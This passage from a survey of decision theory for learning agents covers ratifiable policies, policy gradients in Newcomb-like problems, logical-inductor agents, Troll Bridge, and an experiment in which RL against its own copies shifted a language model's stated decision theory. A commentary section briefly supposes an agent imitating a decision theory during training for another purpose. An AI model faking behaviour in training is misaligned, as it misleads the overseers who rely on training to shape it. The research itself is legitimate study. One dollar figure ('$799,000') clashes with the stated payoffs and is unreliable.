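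In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the opaque box is full with the same probability p. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
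|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, yet the best policy is always to take one box.

### Where a value-based learner can settle

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that very policy. Writing q_π(s, a) for the true value of action a in state s under policy π, the condition is that

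π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(s, a) is the highest value available in s.

Only the policy of always taking both boxes passes this test, since switching to one box would earn 0 instead of 5. Always taking one box fails, since taking both would earn 15 instead of 10. Any mixture of the two also fails, because it sometimes takes one box, which earns 5 less than taking both.

The term comes from philosophers who distinguish a decision from the act it selects and hold that a rational decision selects an act that is best given that decision. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act.

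The paper's main theorem is that a learner meeting two conditions can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In the long run, the learner must almost always take an action with the highest estimated value, and if its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true values under that policy. If it converged to a policy that kept taking an inferior action, its estimates would come to show that the action was inferior and it would stop taking it, contradicting the assumption that it had converged. Q-learning and SARSA with a table of values meet the second condition in continuous problems if they try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. The theorem also applies to neural networks whose estimates become accurate in the same way.

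A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies. If it always takes one box and never tries taking both, it cannot discover the payoff of 15, so it can keep taking one box. For such learners, the theorem requires only that all the actions the policy takes have equal value, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action. Even this weaker condition excludes the best policy in some problems. In one example, action 1 always pays exactly 1 more than action 2, but both payoffs drop sharply as the policy moves away from an even mixture. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505, but no value-based learner can settle on it, because the learner would find that action 1 is better.

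Every continuous Newcomb-like decision process has at least one ratifiable policy, and some have several. Suppose two players follow the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing a, which earns 2; always choosing b, which earns 1; and choosing a with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 on average. In symmetric games, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them, meaning that neither player could gain by changing policy alone.

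### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. When Death knows only the policy, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, and this is also the best policy. An epsilon-greedy learner can't converge to this policy because the learner always gives most of its probability to a single action.

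A softmax learner can mix evenly, but it also fails on the Repellor Problem, a three-action problem constructed by Bell and colleagues. Each action gives more reward when the policy often takes the next action in a cycle. While all three probabilities are above 1/4, each action also gets a bonus that grows with its own probability. Mixing evenly is the only ratifiable policy. But if the learner starts to favour one action slightly, that action's bonus grows and the learner favours it more. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly enough almost surely never converges on this problem.

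Bell and colleagues also ran simulations to see how much the cooling rate matters. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo is 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3 and earns about 6.7 on average. Always going to Aleppo earns 5. The softmax learner's temperature on round n was n^−α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. A run counted as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. They ran 20,000 simulations for each of a range of α values, and 510,000 for each value tested between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success curve had an unexplained kink. The learner reliably found the right mixture if it cooled slowly enough.

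Slow cooling doesn't seem to help in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move with the same probabilities as the agent, and the agent scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five softmax runs with temperature 1/log t, the probability of playing rock showed no sign of settling. In five epsilon-greedy runs with ε = 0.01, the learners moved from one favourite to another in phases that grew longer. A learner that has mostly played rock finds that paper does best, switches to paper, and then finds that scissors does best. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges here. Mixing evenly is ratifiable and loses 3 points a round on average. Always playing rock would draw every round, but a value-based learner that explores won't keep doing so, because paper looks better.

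Failing to settle isn't always bad for the learner. In Newcomb's problem it can lead to a lot of one-boxing, as a calculation from the payoffs above shows. Take an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 that keeps a plain average of all the rewards from each action. While it favours one-boxing, p is 0.95, so one-boxing yields 9.5 on average and its occasional two-boxing yields 14.5. The average for two-boxing soon overtakes the average for one-boxing, and the learner switches. Now p is 0.05 and two-boxing yields only 5.5, so its average falls quickly. The average for one-boxing hardly moves because the learner rarely takes one box, so the learner soon switches back.

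Such a learner ends up favouring one box on about 94% of trials, with both averages near 9.5. It never converges, so the theorem doesn't apply. If it had started by favouring both boxes, it would usually have kept doing so, because its few one-box trials would have yielded about 0.5. The difference comes from pooling trials from two policies, which makes the policy a confounder.

This agrees with what Bell and colleagues prove about learners whose exploration falls to zero. If the share of trials in which the agent takes each action approaches a limit, then all actions with a positive limiting share must give the same reward when the agent always takes them. Always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so only one of them can keep a positive share, and the theorems don't rule out one-boxing.

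### Adjusting the policy directly

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work. These methods adjust the policy's probabilities without first estimating the value of each action. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, the policy earns 5 + 5p, so its true gradient with respect to p is +5, and a learner using the basic method should raise p.

The standard estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies each reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. That derivative is 1/p for one-boxing and −1/(1 − p) for two-boxing. The average of the estimator is therefore

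p × 10p × (1/p) − (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) × 1/(1 − p) = 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5

The learner lowers p on average, and its reward falls from 10 towards 5. More data would only make the estimate of −5 more precise.

The missing amount is the effect of the policy on the box. Raising p raises the payoff of both actions at a rate of 10, and adding this to −5 gives the true gradient of +5. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows where this term drops out. The derivation differentiates the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions, and the terms for the environment vanish because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. The proof in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also assumes that rewards and transitions don't depend on those parameters. This assumption is correct in an ordinary environment, and it means the learner needn't know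 how the environment works. It fails when a predictor reads the policy, because what is in the box then depends on the policy's parameters.

The same estimator works with a predictor that foresees the realised action 90% of the time. Each action's average payoff then doesn't depend on p, so the true gradient and the average estimate both equal the $799,000 difference between the two average payoffs, and the learner ends up taking one box.

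### Stable policies and optimal policies

Separate research on "performative" reinforcement learning studies the same difficulty, with applications including recommendation systems and traffic routing. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a performatively optimal policy as one that earns the most once the environment has responded to it, and a performatively stable policy as one that is optimal in the environment it brings about. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is performatively optimal and always taking both is performatively stable. A stable policy corresponds to a ratifiable one, because each is compared with alternatives while the environment's response is held fixed.

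Much of this research has focused on reaching stable policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes some earlier assumptions by letting the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Learners can then always reach a weak, local form of stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. In some multi-step problems, they still cannot reach a stronger form, which compares the mixture with every alternative policy.

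These guarantees don't help a learner take one box in Newcomb's problem. Mandal's definition compares a mixture with an alternative policy inside the environments that the mixture produced, and ignores how the alternative would change them. With the payoffs above, a mixture that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p, while always taking both boxes in the same environment would earn 5 + 10p. The shortfall is 5p, which is zero only if the mixture never takes one box.

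Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm estimates the full gradient by trying slightly different policies and comparing what each one earns. In Newcomb's problem, a learner could try p = 0.6 and earn 8, then try p = 0.4 and earn 7. The estimated slope is (8 − 7)/0.2 = 5, which has the correct sign. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets close to the optimum in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the objective includes a large enough bonus for randomness. But the method needs feedback from each policy's own environment, so the self-driving car company would have to keep each version on the road until other drivers had noticed how it behaved.

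If the learner reinforces whole policies, the result of the law-of-effect argument holds again. Suppose it keeps one average reward for "always take one box" and another for "always take both". The averages approach 10 and 5, and it chooses the policy with the higher evidential expected utility. Bell and colleagues noted that earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, including Albert and Heiner's evolutionary model, mostly assigned values to policies in this way. They mentioned that a network might be trained to predict a policy's expected utility from its description, but didn't know how practical this would be.

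The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built also scores whole policies. In their test, the clear box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing, and the predictor read the agent's probability of one-boxing with varying accuracy. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy in each case. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that scoring policies leads to one-boxing when the predictor is accurate enough, but not how an agent would learn that the environment predicts its policy.

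### Why two-boxing doesn't show that a learner follows CDT

A value-based learner that settles in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem makes the choice that CDT recommends, which is to take both boxes. But it isn't following CDT, because it would choose differently if the predictor changed. Suppose the opaque box depends on the agent's actual action in a fraction w of trials, and only on its policy in the rest. One-boxing then pays 10w + (1 − w)10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + (1 − w)10p, where p is the chance that the box is full in the policy-only trials. The same learner will prefer one box when w is above 1/2, or above 0.001 with the traditional $1,000 and $1,000,000. CDT recommends two boxes for any w, as long as the predictor still makes all its predictions before the agent acts.

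Two-boxing here doesn't rule out EDT either. As in the tickle defence, an agent that already knows its policy learns nothing more about the box's contents from its action, so it should take both boxes under either CDT or EDT.

As in Albert and Heiner's model, CDT itself recommends one-boxing to an agent that can choose its policy before the predictor reads it. The value-based learner two-boxes because it compares actions while treating the policy's effects as fixed.

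### Training a language model against its own copies

A 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tested what this kind of training does to a language model. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. The basic payoffs to each player were:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
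|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Both instances have the same weights and the same prompt, so they cooperate with the same probability p, but each samples its answer separately. The average reward is 2p − 1 for cooperating and 2p for defecting, and the policy's expected reward is p. As in Newcomb's problem, the action with the lower average reward is the one that better policies choose more often. A standard policy-gradient estimate therefore has the wrong sign, giving −1 for the derivative of expected reward with respect to p when the true value is +1.

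The 32 training prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate". In one of the published prompts, two vendors at a fair decide whether to hold or slash their prices, and the other vendor is an instance of the same model reading the same sheet. At each of 70 training steps, the experimenters sampled 16 responses to each prompt. They scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. With these payoffs, a response that defects never scores below that average. If 90% of the responses cooperate, for example, cooperating earns about 0.8 and defecting about 1.8. Training continued until the model converged on defection.

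The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On a benchmark of 130 questions, where an answer can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Only three of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor and three were abstract, so the change went well beyond the training task.

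Kimi's answers also depended on how the experimenters phrased the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when they asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no all 20 times both before and after training. When asked for the correct decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory, a rival to both EDT and CDT, all 100 times. A model's stated view evidently has sources other than this kind of training pressure.

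The experimenters designed the set-up to produce the effect with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on exact copies of the twin prisoner's dilemma. They expect similar but possibly much weaker pressure in more ordinary training with several agents, though they have no good estimate of how strong it would be.

*Alex Mallen's Shortform* discusses what kind of agent such training would produce. Mallen accepts that standard algorithms reward the actions CDT would choose, because they draw actions at random given the policy, so one player's action is no evidence about the other's. But he doesn't think this guarantees an agent that follows CDT, because an agent could imitate CDT during training for some other purpose, or acquire habits that merely happened to earn reward there. He thinks CDT is likely particularly for an agent that cares only about its reward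 in the current episode. If such an agent gave up some of that reward to cooperate with itself across episodes, training would remove the tendency. It would also have no reason to fake CDT in order to protect another decision theory, since it doesn't care what happens after the episode. Even so, Mallen thinks it might change its decision theory after long reflection, or endorse EDT in conversation if it expected a reward for doing so.

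A commenter objected that the outcome depends on how the designer assigns the rewards. If each instance also receives its copy's reward, training favours cooperation. With the payoffs above, cooperating would then give a reward of 1 + p and defecting a reward of p. Another commenter replied that this changes the game rather than the agent's decision theory. That seems right, since cooperating now gives a higher reward whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends it too.

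To cooperate without a change in the rewards, an agent would have to treat its own action as evidence about what its copy will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that do this. A standard model-based learner predicts how the world will respond to its actions. These agents also predict their own actions, and they hold beliefs about a universe that contains them. Such an agent can learn that similar agents behave similarly, so its own cooperation becomes evidence that its copy will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, each agent's policy comes close to a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choice correlates with other agents' choices.

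The strength of that evidence depends on how unsure the agent is of its own policy, according to a note to the Kimi experiment. Suppose two copies draw their actions independently with the same unknown probability of cooperating. If the agent thinks this probability is either 0 or 1, its own choice reveals its copy's, and EDT recommends cooperating. If it considers every probability equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate of the probability to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. An agent that has watched itself play many times and knows it cooperates, say, 70% of the time learns nothing about its copy from its next move, so EDT again recommends defecting.

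## Attempts to learn causal expectations from exploratory actions

The most direct way for a learner to form causal expectations is to judge each action by what happened when the learner took it at random. Medical researchers similarly toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug, because the coin has no connection with the patients' chances of recovery. A learner that explores already runs small trials of this kind, so it would seem able to follow CDT just by keeping the results of its exploratory actions separate from those of its deliberate ones.

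Much of the work on this method concerns agents that can reason about their own programs. Such an agent can often predict its next action, which causes problems even when nobody else is predicting that action.

### Actions the agent never takes

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about how much money it gets chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. There is no catch, so it should take the ten. But if it always takes the five, it never observes what happens when it takes the ten, so a false belief about the ten can last indefinitely.

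*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how this can happen to an agent that uses a logical inductor. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own output, and works like a betting market. Programs called traders buy and sell shares in a statement. Each share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the market price serves as the probability. Traders that bet badly lose their wealth and therefore their influence on prices. For each bill, the agent uses the inductor to estimate how much money to expect given that it takes that bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate.

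Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five, and less if it takes the ten. The agent follows the market's estimates and takes the five. The first bet was accurate, and the market cancels the second because the agent didn't take the ten. The trader has lost nothing, so it can make the same bets in every later round.

A commenter pointed out an easy fix for this case. The inductor could give probability 1 to whatever it has already proved, and it can prove what each bill is worth. The fix doesn't help when the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions and has to generalise from experience, as a learner does.

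An agent that relies entirely on proof can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much it would get by taking each bill. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is better, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing".

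1. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five.
2. P would then be true. The first half holds because the five is worth $5. The second half holds because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.
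5. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five.

Researchers call beliefs like P spurious counterfactuals. The obvious remedy is to have the agent sometimes take each action, but a little natural uncertainty about its own behaviour isn't enough. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a choice between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray strikes the agent and makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would. If the agent learns it was struck, it must pay $1,000 for a check-up. If an EDT agent believes it almost always takes the $1, it will conclude that it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it, for a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, which keeps the belief true.

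Deliberate exploration gives the agent more representative evidence. With exploration added, Garrabrant's agent learns to take the ten on all but a small share of rounds. But an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes take a bad action at random, and one of these could be disastrous. Exploration also works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat the rounds without exploration as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from exploring.

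### Two agents built on a logical inductor

Demski compared two agents that take their expectations from a logical inductor and explore in a way that the inductor can't foresee. The exploration rule for round n uses a statement about its own probability:

Sₙ = "the inductor gives Sₙ a probability below ε in round n"

The agent explores whenever Sₙ is true. If the price of Sₙ were clearly below ε, Sₙ would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were clearly above ε, Sₙ would be false and they would profit by selling it. So the price settles extremely close to ε, sometimes just below and sometimes just above, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit. With ε = 0.01, the agent explores on about one round in a hundred without needing random numbers. When it explores, it takes the action it least expects to take, so in the long run it takes each of its k actions on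 at least a fraction ε/k of the rounds.

The evidential agent, LIEDT, then takes the action with the highest value of

E[U | A = a]

and the causal agent, LICDT, takes the action with the highest value of

E[U | A = a and the agent is exploring]

The added condition is supposed to remove the correlations that make EDT and CDT disagree, since the agent doesn't take exploratory actions for its usual reasons. Exploration also keeps both quantities well defined, because no action's probability falls to zero.

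By the usual account, LIEDT should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Demski proved that it takes both if the predictor knows only the agent's action probabilities. In this version, the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. Let p be the probability that the inductor gives to one-boxing. The opaque box then holds 10p, and taking one box means giving up 1:

U = 10p − 1 for one box, U = 10p for both boxes

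1. The inductor has access to p, because p is its own output. When the agent chooses, p is a known number.
2. The agent sometimes takes each action, so the inductor's two conditional expectations approach their true values, 10p − 1 and 10p.
3. The value for two-boxing is higher by 1 whatever p is, so LIEDT learns to take both boxes except when it explores.

With ε = 0.01, p falls to about 0.005 and the agent earns about 0.05 a round, while an agent that always took one box would earn 9. LIEDT ends up with a ratifiable policy, like the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied. It learns nothing about the box from its action that it didn't already know from p.

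If the predictor instead knows the action itself, even on exploratory rounds, one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields nothing. LIEDT and LICDT then both learn to take one box.

### XOR blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) introduced XOR blackmail, the termite problem that Kosoy raised. In the paper's version, an artificial agent plays the stock market, and the blackmailer is an AI researcher who is well known for honesty and can read the agent's source code. As in the termite version, the letter arrives only if either there is a disaster or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The letter explains this rule, and the blackmailer is never wrong.

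Demski's version for a learning agent repeats the problem, with a disaster that happens on 1% of rounds and costs 2, and a demand for 1:

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster (99% of rounds) | Letter arrives, agent loses 1 | No letter, agent loses nothing |
| Disaster (1% of rounds) | No letter, agent loses 2 | Letter arrives, agent loses 2 |

An agent that always pays loses an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 per round, while one that never pays loses 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

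Once the letter has arrived, EDT again recommends paying and CDT recommends refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. Even an agent that knows itself perfectly and knows it will pay still associates refusing with a disaster.

LICDT was meant to reason causally, but Demski proved that it learns to pay:

1. When a letter arrives and exploration makes the agent pay, there is never a disaster. The agent loses 1.
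2. When a letter arrives and exploration makes it refuse, there is always a disaster. The agent loses 2.
3. The inductor learns both facts, so after a letter LICDT expects −1 from paying and −2 from refusing.
4. It therefore pays on every round when a letter arrives and it isn't exploring.

### Why the trial misleads the agent

A randomised trial works because nothing is correlated with the random assignment beforehand, so anything that turns out to be correlated with it must be an effect of it. LICDT assumes the same about its exploration, but the blackmailer can predict the exploration even though the agent can't. Letters arrive on 99% of the rounds when exploration would make the agent pay, and on 1% of the rounds when it would make the agent refuse. If the exploration were a true randomised trial, the letter would have to be an effect of the action.

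Demski argues that this will happen with any predictor that knows more about the agent's action than the agent does. As long as the agent assumes it can run randomised trials, it can't learn that such a predictor acts earlier in the causal order.

In Pearl's terms, the agent has a graph with one arrow from its action to the letter and another from the disaster to the letter. Intervening on the action doesn't change the chance of a disaster by itself. But the agent has also seen the letter, and on this graph

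P(disaster | do(pay), letter) = 0
P(disaster | do(refuse), letter) = 1

So paying is the right choice given the graph, and the mistake is the arrow from the action to the letter. Kosoy similarly describes a reward learner that takes one box because it believes its choice fills the box.

The agent's exploration does contain the information it needs. The average loss is 1.01 over all the rounds when exploration would make the agent pay, including those without a letter, and 0.02 over those when exploration would make it refuse. LICDT can't use these averages because it considers only rounds that match what it has just observed. An agent that used them would be choosing a policy for letters in general, before it knew whether one had arrived.

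Demski argues against dismissing LIEDT and LICDT as bad implementations of EDT and CDT, because the familiar verdicts of those theories depend on an unstated assumption about what the agent can work out. When a program faces a predictor that has read its code, the action and the prediction are logically correlated, since both follow from the same computation. Whether an evidential agent finds this correlation depends on how it handles uncertainty about that computation. LIEDT knows its own action probabilities so well that, against a predictor with the same knowledge, no correlation remains.

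According to Demski, the two agents therefore act alike in both problems. They take one box and pay the blackmailer if the predictor knows which action they actually take. They take both boxes and refuse to pay if the predictor knows no more about the action than they do.

### When the two agents should agree

If an agent settles on one favourite action, it takes the others only while exploring, so LIEDT's and LICDT's expectations for those others are the same. The expectations can differ only for the favourite, and only if taking it deliberately has a different expected payoff from taking it at random. Demski rules this out by defining a fair problem as one where an action's expected payoff depends on the agent's action probabilities but not on whether the agent was exploring.

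The formal conjecture covers a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on the action taken and the probabilities that the agent's own inductor gives to its actions, and changes smoothly with those probabilities. Demski conjectures that LICDT and LIEDT can settle on the same mixtures of actions, though perhaps with different logical inductors. This leaves open whether either agent settles at all, and when there are several such mixtures, two particular agents may settle on different ones.

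Demski proved agreement only for a much simpler case, in which the payoff depends on the action alone and no two actions have the same payoff. Both agents then learn to take the best action whenever they aren't exploring. Demski has also used a betting argument to claim that CDT ought to equal EDT. By 2021, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", with some mathematics left to work out.

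### Environments that react to exploration

Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action regularly. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who won't steal. A random theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or wouldn't think a one-off worth punishing. But if the agent concluded from this that it should steal regularly, the interviewer would see that in its code and not trust it.

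The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. Garrabrant supposes that the agent starts out cooperating. When exploration makes it defect, the opponent hasn't predicted this and still cooperates, so the agent does better than it would have by cooperating. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to expect it. The agent never discovers that its change of habit led the opponent to stop cooperating, because no single exploratory action changes what the opponent expects.

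Another way to explore is for the agent to do something else whenever it is too sure what it is going to do. This makes exploration unpredictable to the agent by design, but it has odd effects when a perfect predictor is involved. Suppose that disasters in XOR blackmail happen once in 10,000 rounds, and that the agent switches whenever it is more than 99% sure of its action. If it were disposed to pay on 5% of rounds, then among the rounds with letters it would pay on about 99.8%:

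0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.998

On seeing a letter, the agent would be 99.8% sure that it was about to pay, so the rule would make it refuse. It can therefore pay on at most about 1% of rounds. The agent escapes most of the blackmail, but it refuses because it is so confident that it will pay, which Demski calls a terrible reason.

The same rule hurts the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the larger box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that kept finding the larger box full would become nearly certain that it was about to take one box, and the rule would then make it take both. The predictor foresees this, so after finitely many rounds the agent never sees the larger box full again.

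### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which the environment directly penalizes exploration. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. For an exploring agent, a dumb reason is either that it was exploring or that its logic is inconsistent. A deliberate crossing by an agent with consistent logic is safe.

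LICDT judges crossing by its exploratory crossings, all of which end in an explosion, so it will never cross deliberately, although a deliberate crossing would be safe.

An ordinary reinforcement learner isn't bound to fail in this way. Take an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 that keeps one average for all its crossings. If its first estimate for crossing is high enough, it crosses deliberately on 90% of rounds and by exploration on another 5%. Its average for crossing is then

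(0.90 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.95 ≈ 8.9

and it carries on crossing. If its first estimate is low, it crosses only by exploration, finds that crossing costs 10 every time, and stays put. Demski doesn't think that either outcome shows anything wrong with how the learner reasons, since it is reacting sensibly to what happens when it crosses.

The more surprising result concerns agents that can prove things about themselves. Such an agent can know that exploration is what makes crossing dangerous and still become certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses:

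1. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing pays −10, and suppose that it crosses anyway.
2. It can also prove that staying put pays 0, so it wouldn't have chosen to cross. It must have crossed because it was exploring or because its logic is inconsistent.
3. In either case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.
4. So a proof that crossing pays −10 would make it true that crossing pays −10.
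5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing pays −10.

The agent then refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion, because it no longer regards the explosion as a risk to weigh against the 10 it could gain. Demski reports that an exploring agent with a logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

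Some readers doubted that the reasoning is faulty. One summarised it as a sensible train of thought, in which an agent that requires proof would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good, but such a proof would show that its logic was inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replied by analogy that a chess player shouldn't reject a move on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and then go on to lose. The player has to work out where the move leads first. The reply is most persuasive for agents that reason with probabilities, since they can take a small risk without proof that the bridge is safe.

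Without exploration, or a logical rule that does the same job, an agent can reason itself out of taking the ten-dollar bill, but exploration makes the agent vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski considers either finding another way to rule out spurious counterfactuals or accepting that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to it.

### Separate predictions for each action

An agent might avoid random exploration by getting a separate set of predictions for each action. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* uses one prediction market per action. In the market for action a, traders bet on what the world will be like if the agent takes a. The agent takes the action whose market gives the highest expected utility. It then updates the traders' budgets using only the bets they made in that action's market.

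Benson-Tilsen expects this scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals too. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, a wealthy trader can bet accurately in the market for taking the five and absurdly in the market for taking the ten. If the agent takes the five, the scheme scores only the accurate bet.

The scheme lacks a rule that forces the agent to test claims that actions it hasn't been taking would bring higher rewards. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* supplies one. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended action and a promised reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. On average, the agent's estimates must not exceed the rewards it actually gets. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended action. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis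 only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total promised.

Suppose the rewards are 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. An agent that always takes the five can't accurately estimate its reward at more than 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" predicts a higher reward, so the agent has to test it, and every test yields exactly 1. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and in the long run it takes the ten on nearly all rounds without having to take any action at random.

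This abandons the causal quantity, however. The theory defines rewards only for the actions the agent takes, so there is no fact about what reward another action would have brought. Its agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem and, according to the paper, generally agree with EDT. Its authors considered combining a logical inductor with random exploration instead, but didn't think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomise.

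In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, a researcher who posts as Nisan tried to keep the counterfactuals in cases where the predictor is weaker than the agent and can't foresee its exploration. In this proposal, the agent decides early in its reasoning whether to explore, at a stage that even a weak predictor can follow, and compares actions using its beliefs from that stage. The predictor can then foresee exploratory one-boxing and fill the box, so the agent learns to take one box.

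But those early beliefs leave out whatever the agent worked out later. Suppose some rounds offer an extra reward for taking both boxes, and the agent can identify those rounds only in the later stage of reasoning. Nisan tried to add back the later knowledge after removing everything in it that revealed the agent's own action. Nisan later said the article had major flaws. The main theorem needed a different definition, and much depended on someone choosing the right information to add back.

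Nisan's next attempt concerned an agent that observes something about the world and can tell from its observation whether it is about to explore. If it isn't exploring and updates on the whole observation, it gives probability zero to the actions it wouldn't choose. If it ignores the observation, it loses useful information. Suppose it sees a card that reads "not exploring, red". To work out what would happen if it took another action, it has to decide which card it would have seen if it had been exploring in the same state of the world, perhaps "exploring, red" or "exploring, blue".

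Nisan calls a rule for matching the cards a thin counterfactual. Before seeing any card, the agent picks the rule with the highest expected utility. It uses the rule to infer the state of the world from the card, forgets whether it is exploring, and then conditions on each action. Nisan proved that such an agent gets the highest possible utility in these problems. If the agent explores with probability ε and no reward is larger than M, its estimate for the action it deliberately takes is off by less than 4M√ε, with probability at least 1 − √ε. With ε = 0.0001, the error is below 4% of M at least 99% of the time.

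The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's estimates for the other actions are accurate, as CDT would need. It also covers only problems in which the state of the world is independent of exploration and exploration affects the payoff only through the action. Troll Bridge breaks the second condition, and Nisan expected that the agent would be afraid to cross. Both conditions are causal assumptions that Nisan's framework takes as given. Nisan observes in *counterfactuals thick and thin* that people can usually use a causal model of the physical world to identify the correct counterfactual, but nobody has an equivalent for logical uncertainty.

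## Where the causal model would come from

A learner whose own trials can mislead it might rely on a causal model instead. Pearl's theory of causal inference explains how to use one. With a correct causal graph, an agent can often calculate what an action would cause from records in which nobody intervened, and can sometimes prove that this is impossible. But the theory requires a graph to start with, and somebody has to decide where the agent's own decision belongs in it.

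### What a graph makes calculable

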